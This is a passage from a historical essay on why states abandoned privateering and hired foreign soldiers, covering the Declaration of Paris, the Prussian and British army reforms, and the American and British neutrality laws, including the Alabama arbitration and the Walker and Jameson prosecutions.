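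Confederate privateering declined anyway. The Union navy was blockading Southern ports, and Britain had barred both sides from bringing prizes into its harbors, so captains had few places to take the ships they captured. This fits Lemnitzer's point about ports, although the blockade alone might have had much the same effect. The South's most destructive raiders were government warships such as the British-built *Alabama*, over which the United States later won damages. Their captains did not depend on selling prizes, so they could burn them.

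### From Prussia's volunteer navy to the Hague

Prussia had signed the Declaration, but it had a small navy when it went to war with France in 1870. That July its king invited shipowners to lend vessels to the navy. The crews would wear naval uniform and serve under naval discipline, and the government would pay a premium for any French warship they captured or destroyed. France protested to Britain that this was privateering under another name. The British government's lawyers disagreed, because the ships would be under naval command. This volunteer navy never put to sea.

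The Prussians had begun the war by applying Marcy's principle and sparing French merchant ships, while French warships hunted German traders as far as American waters. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian leader, thought the French blockade violated the Declaration, and he concluded that a state whose enemy broke the law could retaliate without limit against that enemy's trade. Hattendorf notes that Germany used this reasoning again to justify its unrestricted submarine campaign in the First World War. Retaliation was the only means of enforcing the Declaration, and in Bismarck's reading it removed the protections the Declaration was supposed to give.

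Neither the United States nor Spain had acceded to the Declaration when they went to war in 1898. The United States announced that it would not commission privateers. Spain reserved its right to do so but never used it. Both countries instead used armed merchant ships as naval auxiliaries, which raised the same question as the Prussian scheme of how much control a government needed over a private ship before it counted as a warship.

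The Second Hague Peace Conference answered this in 1907, in a convention on converting merchant ships into warships. A converted ship had to belong to the state's naval forces and carry their outward marks. Its commander had to hold a government commission and appear on the navy list, and its crew had to be under naval discipline. A government could therefore still use privately built ships, but only by temporarily absorbing them into its navy. Crawford says the convention was meant to reaffirm the 1856 abolition of privateering.

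The American delegation went to the Hague hoping to abolish privateering and the capture of merchant ships together. It failed, and the United States did not join the convention on merchant ships either. Lemnitzer notes in a 2014 chapter on the Marcy amendment that the amendment had been official American policy throughout the preceding fifty years.

### How the United States stopped without signing

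The United States last commissioned privateers in the War of 1812. The legal historian Nicholas Parrillo (2007) calls the shift away from privateering the "de-privatization" of American warfare. The United States accepted no general treaty against privateering until 1961, long after it had stopped the practice, so the Declaration cannot fully explain why it stopped.

The economist Alexander Tabarrok offers an explanation based on incentives in *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers* (2007). He argues that privateering was always a government program, but never achieved exactly what the government wanted. When the *Comet* captured the British merchant ship *Hopewell* in 1812, an able seaman's share of the prize was $210.78, about seven months' ordinary pay. Prize money rewarded crews for capturing rich merchant ships, but gave them no reason to fight a warship or destroy a ship they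 could not sell. A government that wanted privateers to do something else had to change the rates of pay, whereas it could order a naval officer to do it.

This difficulty arose in several ways during the War of 1812. Privateers often released a captured ship in return for a promise of ransom, so that they didn't have to put a crew aboard and send it to port. They also freed prisoners on parole, because guarding and feeding them was expensive. Both practices were profitable, but they left enemy ships and sailors available for the war. Congress outlawed ransoms in 1813, as Britain had in 1782. It raised the bounty for each prisoner brought in from $20 in 1812 to $25 in 1813 and $100 in 1814. In March 1813 it also offered half the value of any armed British vessel that a privateer destroyed. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh observe that the privateers were becoming government contractors whom Congress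 paid for destruction.

Tabarrok argues that governments tolerated these problems while they could not afford a large navy or supervise one properly. Direct command became the better choice once navies were cheaper relative to state revenue and easier to monitor. He and Nowrasteh add that technology increased the advantage of navies over privateers. A few extra cannon could turn an eighteenth-century merchant ship into a raider, but later warships grew less and less like merchant ships.

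They also point out that privateers competed with the navy for sailors. British privateers paid better than the Royal Navy, and their crews were exempt from impressment, or forced naval service. This competition may have made British admirals welcome the end of privateering, but it cannot explain why the end came in 1856. The major powers had fought no war among themselves between 1815 and 1854, so privateers had not been taking the navy's men for decades.

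Tabarrok's explanation fits the American case better than the British one. Britain had the strongest navy in the world and little need to license privateers, but that does not explain why it would bargain to stop others from licensing them. Lemnitzer's account does explain this. For the United States, Tabarrok's theory predicts that the government would hold on to privateering while its navy was weak and lose interest as the navy grew, which is roughly what happened. In 1856 Marcy defended privateers as a substitute for a fleet. By 1890 the naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan was arguing, with great influence, that raiding an enemy's commerce could not by itself decide a war between modern navies.

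Mahan still wanted to attack enemy merchant ships, however. In a war plan of the same year he proposed arming every American ship that was fast enough to hunt them, to make the enemy scatter its fleet. Just before the 1907 conference he opposed the immunity of private property that American diplomats were still demanding. He argued that trade paid for wars, and that the rule had suited the United States only when the country was weaker. By then his objection to the Marcy amendment was much the same as Britain's in 1856.

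Congress removed one more private incentive in 1899, when it abolished prize money for naval crews and brought their pay roughly into line with the army's. The United States kept its formal position on privateering much longer. Crawford dates the end of the American commitment to immunity at sea to the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, after which the government had no bargaining reason to withhold its consent to the ban on privateering. It gave that consent by implication in April 1961, when President Kennedy deposited the ratification of a United Nations convention that used the 1907 definition of a warship. According to Crawford, nobody remarked on it at the time.

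## From mercenary armies to citizen armies

One by one, states gave up hiring foreign soldiers, without a treaty like the Declaration of Paris, which ended privateering. France abolished its foreign regiments in 1792, Prussia stopped recruiting abroad in 1813, and Britain turned away from the practice only in the 1870s. The most familiar explanation is that citizens fight better than hired men, but the battles that persuaded governments of this are weak evidence for it.

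### How foreign the armies were

The military historian Peter Wilson writes in *Subsidy treaties and troop contracts* that several million Europeans served foreign powers between the early sixteenth and the mid-nineteenth century. Between 1 and 2 million Swiss did so from 1450 to 1850, with up to 80,000 serving at once, and there were probably more Germans. At least 480 foreign regiments served France between 1535 and 1792.

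Rulers hired foreign troops because they kept only small permanent armies, which they had to expand quickly when a war began. Foreign regiments were supposed to arrive already trained, and they often came from near the fighting. Hiring them also let a ruler's own subjects keep working. David Parrott recounts in *The Business of War* (2012) that Frederick the Great of Prussia mocked his grandfather as the "mercenary king" for hiring foreign troops and then renting them out to the Emperor. Yet when Frederick died in 1786, foreigners made up 110,000 of the 195,000 men in Prussian service, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare.

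| Army | Period | Foreigners | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish infantry | 1665–1700 | About a third, sometimes more | Peter Wilson |
| British army | 1701 | 54 percent | Thomson |
| French infantry | 1643–1789 | Between 18 and 31 percent | Peter Wilson |
| Prussian army | 1743 | 66 percent | Thomson |
| Prussian army | 1786 | 56 percent | Weapons and Warfare |
| Prussian and Austrian infantry | Before 1806 | About a third, from other German lands | Peter Wilson |
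| French soldiers | 1799 | 6.5 percent | Peter Wilson |

The estimates for Prussia differ partly because they count different people. Peter Wilson's figure of one third covers only infantrymen from other territories of the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of German states. His Spanish figure leaves out the king's Italian and Belgian subjects, who were neither Spaniards nor foreigners.

### The Hessians and other contracts

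Peter Wilson distinguishes four kinds of agreement. Under an individual capitulation, a soldier enlisted directly in a foreign army, usually for three to eight years. A regimental capitulation supplied a whole unit, which the hiring state meant to keep permanently. An auxiliary convention rented out troops for one campaign or war. The hiring state paid and commanded them, but their own ruler kept legal authority over them and normally got them back at the end. Under a subsidy treaty, a state paid only part of an ally's military costs and did not always take command of the ally's troops. In peacetime Britain often paid a German prince a subsidy to secure first call on his army, then rented the troops through a separate convention when war came.

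The Hessians whom Britain sent to America in 1776 were auxiliaries, lent by a prince who expected them back. British ministers valued such troops because they were ready much sooner than new British recruits, and because Hesse-Cassel was close to the likely battlefields of a European war, though its location was no help in America. Ministers also had little confidence in Britain's own army at the start of any war, but they did not admit this. William Pitt the Elder denounced subsidies for foreign troops for years and voted against the 1755 treaties with Russia and Hesse-Cassel, but he paid such subsidies when he ran Britain's war effort in the Seven Years War.

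The landgrave of Hesse-Cassel was unusual in making large sums from this trade, and even he often had to wait for his money. Peter Wilson finds that supplying troops was generally risky and less profitable than the suppliers hoped. Most princes did it to advance their political ambitions, and the money was a means to that end.

These contracts also settled what would happen to the soldiers when a war ended, an arrangement that Jamaica's privateers lacked in 1713. A rented regiment could return to its own ruler. After the peace treaties of 1697 and 1713, some rulers could not afford to take their soldiers back, so they arranged to transfer them permanently to the hiring state's army.

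### What each explanation predicts

According to efficiency accounts, states adopted citizen armies because these armies won wars. The political scientist Barry Posen wrote in 1993 that the first mass army "depended ultimately upon a political revolution" (quoted in *War and Nationalism*, a 2015 encyclopedia article). The revolution's ideology stressed the equality and community of all Frenchmen, which gave ordinary men a reason to fight for the state. Other governments then had to imitate France or risk defeat. If this is right, citizen armies should have beaten hired ones because of their spirit or their numbers, and the states in most danger should have adopted citizen armies first.

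Deborah Avant (2000), in *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies*, objects that another kind of army could have won just as well. A small professional force, well trained and well supplied, would have been cheaper and could still have hired foreigners. It would also have fit Enlightenment ideas, which favored merit and rational organization as well as citizenship. She argues that defeat leads states to reconsider how they organize their armies, and that what they choose then depends on domestic politics. Reform is likely when the ruling group is divided or does not feel threatened by it. Once a new kind of army has won a war, reformers elsewhere can use the victory to argue for change, whether or not the army's organization caused it.

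She tests this on three countries over six periods:

| Case | Shock | Ruling group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France before and after 1789 | Defeat in the Seven Years War | Divided interests | Reform |
| Prussia before 1806 | None | Divided ideas | Plans only |
| Prussia after 1806 | Defeat at Jena and Auerstedt | Divided interests and ideas | Reform |
| Britain after the American Revolution | Defeat | United | Little reform |
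| Britain after 1815 | None | United | No reform |
| Britain in the 1870s | Embarrassment in the Crimea and India | Divided ideas | Reform |

Avant defines a citizen army as one whose soldiers fight for their own country, whether they are conscripts or volunteers. So Britain's army qualified once it stopped hiring foreigners, even though Britain did not introduce conscription.

Sarah Percy's *Mercenaries* (2007) gives morality a larger role, arguing that a norm against mercenaries has long restricted states' use of private force. The norm holds that mercenaries are wrong because they use force outside legitimate control and because they fight for private gain instead of a common cause. According to Parrott's summary, she traces it to looting by mercenary companies in the fourteenth century. Percy holds that nobody can understand the nineteenth-century shift to citizen armies without this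 norm. Her argument implies that governments would have felt uneasy about hiring soldiers even when it worked, and would sometimes have stopped even when this weakened them militarily.

A fourth explanation, from Thomson, is that states cut off the supply of mercenaries by forbidding their subjects to fight in other countries' wars. Avant replies that if this were right, governments would have tried to hire mercenaries and failed, and she finds little evidence that they did.

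### France after 1789

French officers began reforming the army after France lost the Seven Years' War in 1763. They standardized the artillery, organized the army into divisions, gave soldiers fixed terms of service and ended the purchase of officers' commissions. Avant attributes their success to the diversity of the French aristocracy, which included old noble families, landowners and newly rich financiers. These groups agreed on little about the army except protecting the officer corps. They drove out a minister who attacked easy posts in the fashionable household regiments but let most technical reforms pass.

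The foreign regiments survived all these changes until the revolutionaries removed them in 1792, twenty-nine years after the defeat, so the defeat was a rather distant cause. The revolutionaries believed that the people were sovereign and that citizens therefore had a duty to defend the country. They also needed soldiers who would fight the supporters of the old monarchy. They hoped for volunteers, got too few, and resorted to conscription.

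The efficiency account does not easily explain this, because no citizen army had yet shown that it could beat Europe's professional armies. The revolutionaries acted on a political principle and then had to make it work. Posen's version can still explain this, because he attributes the first mass army to the revolution and uses military competition only to explain why mass armies spread.

By early 1795, French armies had overrun what are now Belgium and the Netherlands, and the German lands west of the Rhine. Avant cites the historian T. C. W. Blanning, who doubts that patriotic spirit explains these victories, because the soldiers of the old monarchies fought heroically too. He suggests that poverty helped, because the French government could not afford long supply trains, so its armies moved faster and took food from civilians, often at gunpoint. John Lynn, another historian she cites,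 gives more weight to French tactics.

The revolutionaries, and later Napoleon, had good reason to credit the citizen soldier anyway, because his success justified their rule. After the Battle of Marengo, for example, Napoleon published noble last words for one of his generals, who according to eyewitnesses had died instantly.

The need for more soldiers is also a weaker explanation for the shift to citizen armies than it looks. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* examines thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and finds little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in how many men states mobilized. It attributes the growth of armies in the nineteenth century to railways, which let states move and supply far larger forces. Railways may help explain why states did not go back to hiring mercenaries, since the Swiss and German suppliers could never have provided enough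 men for an army of millions. But railways came too late to explain why France and Prussia stopped hiring them.

Although the French government honored the citizen soldier, it soon let foreigners back into the army. By Peter Wilson's figures, nearly a quarter of the 3 million men who served under Napoleon were not French. Many were not mercenaries in the older sense, because they came from states under Napoleon's control, such as Westphalia and Naples, that had to send him troops.

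### Prussia after Jena

Prussia's army was the most imitated of the nineteenth century, so the reasons for its reforms matter most. Before 1806, Prussia was moving away from a citizen army. A 1792 law exempted more Prussians from service, which made foreign recruits more important. Captains often sent their native soldiers home on leave and kept only the foreigners under arms, apparently because they thought the foreigners were better soldiers.

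In October 1806 the French defeated Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt, and the Prussian state nearly collapsed. Avant argues that these battles did not show that citizens fought better. At Auerstedt the Prussians outnumbered the French by about 50,000 to 26,000, but their commander, the Duke of Brunswick, had wasted time arguing for a cautious defense, and several princes insisted on separate commands. King Frederick William III, who accompanied the army, thought spying beneath him, so his generals knew little about where the French were.

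Conservative officers concluded that Prussia needed better generals and more professional training. Reformers, among them Gerhard von Scharnhorst and Hermann von Boyen, instead blamed the relationship between the people and the state. They pointed out how quickly ordinary Prussians had distanced themselves from the army once it had lost.

The king had lost confidence in his conservative advisers and appointed the reformers to the commission that investigated the defeat. They proposed examinations that would let commoners become officers, an end to the harshest physical punishments, and an army of Prussian citizens. They also allied with civilian reformers who wanted to abolish serfdom and create some form of national representation. Many conservatives opposed a citizen army because they feared armed citizens would demand more say in government.

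Prussia rose against France in 1813, stopped recruiting foreigners and made military service a universal obligation. It won, and reformers credited the citizens, but the victory did not settle the argument either. The new militia had about 20,000 poorly trained men, alongside a regular army of about 65,000, and the king had also adopted some of the conservatives' proposals. Prussia's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 made its army the one that other governments studied.

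Efficiency mattered to the Prussian reformers, who chose citizen soldiers because they believed citizens would fight better. The evidence does not show that they were right. It fits imitation better than natural selection among states, because the Prussians copied what they took to be the cause of French success, though other causes were at least as plausible. Avant explains why the reformers' interpretation prevailed, but the severity of the defeat makes her argument hard to test, because a king who had nearly lost his country might also have accepted radical advice from a united officer corps.

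Percy's norm is hard to find in Avant's account of the debate. The reformers said they wanted to bring the army and the nation "into a more intimate union". They were arguing about what citizens could contribute, which did not depend on hired soldiers being immoral. The timing is also a problem for Percy's explanation. If Europeans had disapproved of mercenaries since the fourteenth century, this had not stopped Frederick from filling half his army with foreigners. Disapproval may have made the reformers' ideas easier to accept once the old army had failed, but something else had to change first.

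### Britain, which kept hiring

Britain changed its army little after losing the American war. The army sold officers' commissions, and almost everyone in power wanted to keep the practice. Parliament believed that wealthy officers with a stake in the country would not help the crown seize power. Officers thought of themselves as gentlemen first, and the sales brought in revenue. Members of Parliament associated a mass army with Oliver Cromwell's rule after the English Civil War, and the public could earn more in other work. When war with France came, Britain again hired large numbers of foreigners.

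By October 1810, the Duke of Wellington had 41,000 British and German soldiers in Portugal, and he doubled his army by adding Portuguese regulars, with no loss of quality. His success against Napoleon's forces is some of Avant's best evidence that an army did not need to consist of citizens to win. A defender of the efficiency account could answer that Britain was under less pressure to copy its neighbors because it had a navy and the sea between it and France. But as Avant points out, the same theory would have explained an early British reform equally well, so it is not much help in predicting when states will change.

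Britain last tried to recruit large numbers of soldiers in Europe during the Crimean War, with the Foreign Enlistment Bill of 1854. Conservatives argued that recruiting on the Continent would annoy other governments and make Britain look desperate. They also expected to get only the dregs of foreign societies, who would lower the morale of British troops. Liberals answered that Britain had always used foreigners, and that raising the men at home would disrupt the labor market and send new recruits into battle too soon. Britain went ahead, but the war ended before the foreign troops reached the battlefield.

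Most of the objections in this debate were practical. The worry about looking desperate comes closest to a norm, since it assumes that other countries would think less of a state that had to hire soldiers, but the government was willing to accept that embarrassment. Liu and Kinsey, in *Challenging the Strength of the Anti-Mercenary Norm*, use documents from the Crimean War, among other conflicts, to argue that policymakers were broadly indifferent to mercenaries. They think states restricted mercenaries for other reasons, such as neutrality. Percy could reply that a norm can limit a practice without being the main subject of debate, which is possible but makes her claim harder to check.

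The British army's poor performance in the Crimea and in the Indian Mutiny of 1857 made Liberals more interested in reform. Edward Cardwell became secretary of state for war in 1868 with instructions to save money and make the army more efficient. By then British officers were writing admiringly about the Prussian system. Cardwell first removed the remaining royal control over the army, which ended Parliament's old reason for protecting the sale of commissions, and then abolished the sales. He also let men enlist for short terms and then return to civilian life as reservists the army could recall. He hoped this would supply enough trained British soldiers that the army would not need foreigners.

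Britain thus adopted the idea that its own citizens should fight its wars, but not the conscription that supported this idea on the Continent. Avant's theory explains this combination well. A country that disliked compulsion could accept a volunteer army, and the need to save money left the reforms short of funds for recruiting.

One weakness in her British evidence is that she counts the Crimean War and the Indian Mutiny as shocks comparable to a defeat, although Britain was on the winning side in both. If a badly run victory can count as a shock, most large wars will produce one. The Prussian example had also become much more impressive by 1870. Britain therefore had a shock, a political split and a foreign model at the same time, and we cannot tell from the British case which mattered most.

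### Contractors inside the state's armies

Posen and Avant both try to explain why states replaced hired soldiers. Parrott disputes the assumption that private military organization was inferior, which he says has led historians to treat it as a dead end in the development of the modern army. In his view, the fully state-run army is the exception, a preoccupation of European governments from about 1760 to 1960.

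Parrott's evidence comes mainly from the Thirty Years War of 1618–1648 and the decades around it, when contractors raised whole armies on their own credit and fed and armed them through networks of merchants. In an interview published by Cambridge University Press, *David Parrott on 'The Business of War'* (2012), he says that these contractors were more flexible than states and managed limited resources better. He also thinks that France was less powerful in war than its size should have made it, from Cardinal Richelieu's time until about 1660, because it refused to let its own subjects run military businesses on this scale.

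Parrott develops the point in a Spanish article, *¿Revolución militar o devolución militar?* (2013). He argues that the Thirty Years War was long because veteran armies on both sides were too mobile and effective for either to gain a lasting advantage, not because contract armies fought badly. Commanders avoided pitched battles because they lost experienced men in them and the outcome seldom decided anything.

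After 1650 most states stopped handing whole armies to contractors, but they still used private money in the armies they ran themselves. In some armies an officer bought his post and then invested in his men's equipment, uniforms and sometimes food. He might recover the money by running the unit as a business, and he could sell his post for more if the regiment was well kept. This arrangement gave the state more control than it had with a contractor such as Wallenstein. It also carried less risk for the officer, because rulers discouraged officers from holding several regiments at once. Private firms continued to supply food, weapons and transport, and their business grew with the armies.

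The state had only partly absorbed the force, because it gained authority over it while officers kept a financial stake. The purchase of commissions in the British army was a late example of this practice, so Cardwell's reforms removed a private interest from the army in the same years that Britain turned away from foreign soldiers.

Parrott thinks revolutionary governments rejected this system in the 1790s because they regarded military service as a citizen's sacred duty, which private profit would taint, and not because the system was already failing. He suggests that if the new French army had lost at Valmy in 1792, officers and contractors might have carried on as before. He also notes that public criticism of military contractors had been growing since the 1760s, often because they were convenient scapegoats for defeats.

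Parrott makes a good case that contractors were effective in the seventeenth century, but this does not show that they could have met the demands of the nineteenth. He says in *The Business of War* that political and industrial change eventually required more men and money than the older methods could provide. A French defeat at Valmy might therefore have delayed the state-run army without preventing it. His account of the period after 1650 is more useful for explaining how the change happened. Governments spent more than a century bringing much of private military business under their own command before they gave it up.

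### Foreign units that survived

States kept paying foreigners to fight. France created its Foreign Legion in 1831 to serve outside mainland France. The British army still recruits Gurkhas in Nepal, and Swiss soldiers guard the Pope.

These units differ from the Hessians mainly in who controls them. A foreign legionnaire signs up with the French state and serves under French command and military law. No prince owns his regiment or can recall it mid-war or rent it to France's enemies. In Peter Wilson's terms, this is close to an individual capitulation, the simplest of the old contracts and the one that gave a supplier the least power. France was already moving toward such terms while it still hired whole regiments. Its 1816 agreement for six Swiss regiments put their men on the same footing as French soldiers and let them keep little more than their own music and red uniforms.

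Where foreign soldiers served also mattered. Avant observes that Britain's main military task after 1815 was in India, where using foreign soldiers was less of an issue than in Europe. The British public, Avant adds, hardly noticed the army's expansion because so much of it was foreign. The Foreign Legion likewise fought its early wars far from French voters. The Swiss Guard is a small bodyguard, so its use has no bearing on who should fight a country's wars.

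The part of Percy's norm that objects to force outside legitimate control fits these exceptions better than the part that objects to fighting for pay. A Gurkha or a legionnaire may enlist for the money, as many British volunteers did under Cardwell's system, but European governments no longer accepted a supplier with its own claim on the troops.

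## Neutrality and foreign enlistment laws

From the 1790s onward, more and more states passed neutrality laws, which forbid people under a state's jurisdiction to fight, recruit or equip forces in wars between other states. After a French envoy licensed privateers in American ports, the United States passed a law in 1794 that became the model for many of the others. Thomson credits these laws with ending mercenary service, but juries often refused to enforce them, and several important states gave up the mercenary trade before they had such a law.

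### The Genêt affair

When France went to war with Britain in 1793, the United States had obligations to the French. It had guaranteed France's possessions in America in 1778 in return for help against Britain. A commercial treaty signed the same day let French privateers bring prizes into American ports and closed those ports to ships that had taken prizes from the French. Many Americans also admired the French Revolution, but a war with Britain and Spain would have ruined their trade. On 22 April President Washington proclaimed that the country would be impartial.

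The new French minister, Edmond-Charles Genêt, had already landed at Charleston and handed out commissions for privateers. The French consul there set up a prize court and condemned a British ship. Genêt also supported plans for Americans to seize Louisiana from Spain. Britain complained, and Genêt spent the summer arguing with Thomas Jefferson, the secretary of state. *The Neutrality Laws of the United States* (Fenwick, 1913) quotes much of their correspondence.

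Genêt pointed out that no American law forbade what his captains were doing, and that liberty "consisted in doing what the laws did not prohibit". He also argued that because the treaty barred France's enemies from fitting out privateers in American ports, it must have allowed France to do so. Jefferson replied that the treaty left open whether France could. The United States had to refuse France's enemies and was free to refuse France, so as a neutral country it should refuse both. He added that a foreign government infringed American sovereignty when it issued military commissions on American soil, above all to American citizens.

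In August Jefferson told Genêt that the United States would return or pay for any prize that privateers from its ports had taken since 5 June. He later accepted that the United States owed Britain compensation for three ships, so the American government was paying for the acts of privateers that another state had licensed.

The missing law that Genêt had pointed out caused difficulty for prosecutors. They charged Gideon Henfield, an American serving on the privateer *Citizen Genet*, with disturbing the peace of the United States and violating its treaties. Two Supreme Court justices and a district judge held that his acts were punishable, but the jury acquitted him. According to Thomson, newspapers praised the jury for upholding the right of free men to fight for liberty, and Washington considered calling a special session of Congress.

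Stopping the ships was easier than punishing the men. Governor Moultrie of South Carolina sympathized with France and did little, so Alexander Hamilton, the treasury secretary, ordered the customs collectors to watch the ports. Thomson reports no evidence that anyone fitted out another French privateer in an American port after 7 August.

### The American acts

Congress supplied the missing law on 5 June 1794. The Neutrality Act created five main offences, all of which a person had to commit within American territory or jurisdiction:

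| Offence | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| As a citizen, accepting and exercising a commission in a foreign state's war | $2,000 | 3 years |
| Enlisting in a foreign force, or hiring someone else to enlist or to go abroad to enlist | $1,000 | 3 years |
| Fitting out and arming a ship to attack a friendly country, or issuing a commission for one | $5,000, and loss of the ship | 3 years |
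| Adding to the guns or war equipment of a belligerent's armed ship | $1,000 | 1 year |
| Preparing a military expedition against a friendly country | $3,000 | 3 years |

The last of these made it a crime to "begin or set on foot or provide or prepare the means for" such an expedition. The President could use the army, navy or militia to stop one. To encourage people to inform, Congress gave informers half the value of a forfeited ship and exempted from punishment any recruit who named his recruiter on oath within thirty days. The act was temporary at first, but Congress made it permanent in 1800.

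American neutrality law left individuals considerable freedom. Nobody could hire an American at home to fight abroad, but he could travel at his own expense and enlist when he arrived. This is still broadly true. According to War on the Rocks, a defense website, American law does not forbid citizens to fight abroad as mercenaries.

The act covered service to a "foreign prince or state", which left out the rebel governments in Spanish America because they were not yet recognized as states. The *Neutrality act of March 3, 1817* therefore extended the ban on arming ships to cover service to any "colony, district, or people". A year later, Congress combined the neutrality laws into a single act, which remains the basis of American law on neutrality.

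Judges made the laws more effective by returning prizes to their owners if the ship that captured them had armed illegally in the United States and later brought them there. This took away the captor's profit even when no jury would convict him. The Supreme Court also considered the case of a ship fitted out in Baltimore to attack Brazilian shipping for Buenos Aires. The ship took on its full armament at St. Thomas, in the Caribbean, but the court held that fitting out a ship could be an offence even if the guns went aboard elsewhere. Thirty years later, Britain relied on the same distinction between fitting out a ship and arming it to defend its conduct over the *Alabama*.

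### Britain's act of 1819

Britain already had two laws against foreign enlistment from the reign of George II, and both carried the death penalty. Sir James Mackintosh, a Whig lawyer, said Parliament passed them to stop exiled supporters of the Stuart kings from forming armies in France and Spain. Others said they were meant for soldiers of fortune, and a speaker in the House of Lords debate noted that the government had used one of them against men enlisting for Prussia.

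In 1819, a Briton who enlisted for Spain risked hanging, but one who joined the colonies in revolt against Spain could not be prosecuted under either British enlistment statute, because nobody had recognized the colonies as states. The attorney general proposed to treat both sides alike, reduce a first offence to a misdemeanor and ban the arming of ships.

Hansard's *Foreign Enlistment Bill* records the opening debate, in which Mackintosh said the bill's true purpose was to stop Britons helping the South Americans. He argued that neutrality required a country to apply its existing laws, not to change them during a war in a way that helped one side. Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, answered that whole regiments were leaving Britain and that warships were being fitted out in its ports. Spain had protested repeatedly and might treat this as a cause for war. He also pointed out that the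 United States, a free and popular government, had already passed two such laws.

Another member, Edward Ellice, estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people had left to join the rebels, and asked whether the government meant to send a fleet to the Pacific to bring back the sailors. Castlereagh said the law would not apply to those who had already gone. London merchants and shipowners petitioned against the bill, partly because they expected it to hurt their trade.

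Mackintosh was right that the change favored Spain in practice, since far more Britons wanted to fight for the rebels. But the old law had favored the rebels, so keeping it would not have been neutral either. *British Neutrality and Spanish-American Independence* (2009) attributes the government's policy to self-interest, because Britain needed good relations with both Spain and Spanish America. The bill passed as the Foreign Enlistment Act, which made it an offence to "equip, furnish, fit out, or arm" a ship for a foreign war without royal permission, but did not mention building one.

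### The *Alabama*

During the American Civil War, the Confederacy lacked the shipyards to build a navy and sent agents to buy ships in Britain. John Laird Sons, of Birkenhead near Liverpool, built one of them. Charles Francis Adams, the American minister, gave the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but it sailed at the end of July 1862, before an order to detain it arrived. It left without guns. Other vessels brought it weapons and ammunition in the Azores, where Captain Raphael Semmes commissioned it as the *Alabama*. In less than two years it captured some 65 American merchant ships, and its crew burned most of them. The USS *Kearsarge* sank it off Cherbourg in June 1864.

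The *Alabama* was a commissioned warship of the Confederate navy, not a privateer, so the Declaration of Paris did not apply to it. Steven Wills of the Center for Maritime Strategy, an American naval research group, says the Confederacy turned to such ships after finding few private owners willing to risk privateering. The private party in the dispute was the shipyard, which had supplied the ship but took no part in the fighting.

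British lawyers argued that the government was not responsible, because nobody had armed the ship in British waters. This was a plausible reading of the 1819 act. In 1863 the government seized another suspected raider, the *Alexandra*, and lost the case. When it detained two ironclads at the Laird yard later that year, it avoided the risk of another defeat in court by buying them for the Royal Navy.

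American demands after the war ran as high as $2 billion or the cession of Canada. In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, Britain and the United States agreed to have five arbitrators in Geneva decide the claims under new rules. A neutral government had to use "due diligence" to prevent anyone from fitting out or arming a ship in its territory if the government had reasonable ground to believe the ship would attack a friendly country. It also had to try to stop such a ship from leaving. Britain denied that these rules had been law in 1862 but let the arbitrators judge its conduct by them.

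In September 1872 the tribunal awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama*, the *Florida* and, for part of its cruise, the *Shenandoah*. It had already set aside the largest claims, which were for the cost of prolonging the war. The duty of due diligence did not make a neutral liable for every ship that escaped. The tribunal held that the care a government owed depended on how much danger the belligerents faced if it failed, and that a government could not use its own weak laws as an excuse. The Americans had also argued, in a passage Fenwick quotes, that a country's own law shows "the nation's estimate of its international duties" but does not limit them.

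This was a stricter test than American courts had applied to American shipbuilders. In the 1790s the Supreme Court considered a ship that New York builders had designed for a possible war with England and a French buyer had then used as a privateer, and it found nothing illegal. The phrase "due diligence" remained controversial. The Hague Conference of 1907 kept the duty but replaced the phrase, requiring a neutral to use "the means at its disposal". Some lawyers now regard neutrality as optional because the United Nations Charter set up a system of collective security. *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* (Tang, 2026) argues that neutrality still binds every state outside a conflict.

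### The act of 1870

Britain tightened its law before the tribunal met. Parliament passed the *Foreign Enlistment Act 1870* within weeks of the outbreak of the Franco-Prussian War that July, and the act dealt directly with the problem of the *Alabama*. It made it an offence to build a ship "having reasonable cause to believe" that a country at war with a friendly state would use it in its forces. If a belligerent had ordered or paid for a ship and then used it in the war, the builder had to prove that he had not known of its purpose.

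A minister with reasonable cause for suspicion could now detain a ship without proof of a crime, and the owner then had to satisfy a court that the suspicion was wrong. If the court found that the minister had no reasonable cause, it could order the Treasury to pay damages. A builder who had signed his contract before the war could finish the work without penalty if he reported it and gave security that the ship would not leave until the war was over.

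The act also banned any "naval or military expedition" against a friendly state and covered British subjects who enlisted abroad. No prison sentence could exceed two years. The main prohibitions applied only to people acting "without the license of Her Majesty", so the government could still permit private help to one side. The act extended to the whole empire, and by Thomson's count fourteen colonies had formally adopted it within seven years.

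### Walker and Jameson

William Walker, a journalist and lawyer, was the best known of the American filibusters. In 1853 he sailed from San Francisco with about 45 men, seized the town of La Paz in Mexico and declared himself president of a new republic. The venture collapsed, and he surrendered to American troops at the border. The government tried him under the Neutrality Act in San Francisco in 1854. The facts were hardly in dispute, but the jury acquitted him in eight minutes.

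The next year Walker took another force to Nicaragua, where he made himself president before a coalition of Central American armies drove him out. When he tried to return in 1857, an American naval officer, Hiram Paulding, landed men on the Nicaraguan coast and arrested him. President Buchanan's administration let Walker go and criticized Paulding for acting on foreign soil. A New Orleans jury then failed to agree on a verdict. In 1860 a British naval captain handed Walker over to Honduras, and a firing squad shot him. Walker's trials support the view, cited by Thomson, that lax enforcement in the nineteenth century was mostly due to massive public support for the offenders.

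Britain had more success prosecuting Leander Starr Jameson, an official of the British South Africa Company, which held a royal charter. At the end of 1895 he led about 500 men, mostly company police, into the Transvaal, a Boer republic, to support a rising that never took place. The Boers captured the force within days and handed its leaders to Britain for trial. In July 1896 a London jury convicted Jameson and five of his officers under the 1870 act.

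The London public had cheered Jameson, but the Lord Chief Justice had the jury answer specific questions of fact, then told them their answers amounted to a guilty verdict. Jameson was sentenced to fifteen months but served less than five because the government released him when he fell ill. Cecil Rhodes, the prime minister of the Cape Colony and the company's leading figure, had helped plan the raid but never stood trial. Jameson became prime minister of the Cape in 1904. According to the encyclopedia entry *Foreign Enlistment Act*, the 1896 trial was the last successful prosecution under the British law.

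### Whether the laws ended mercenary service

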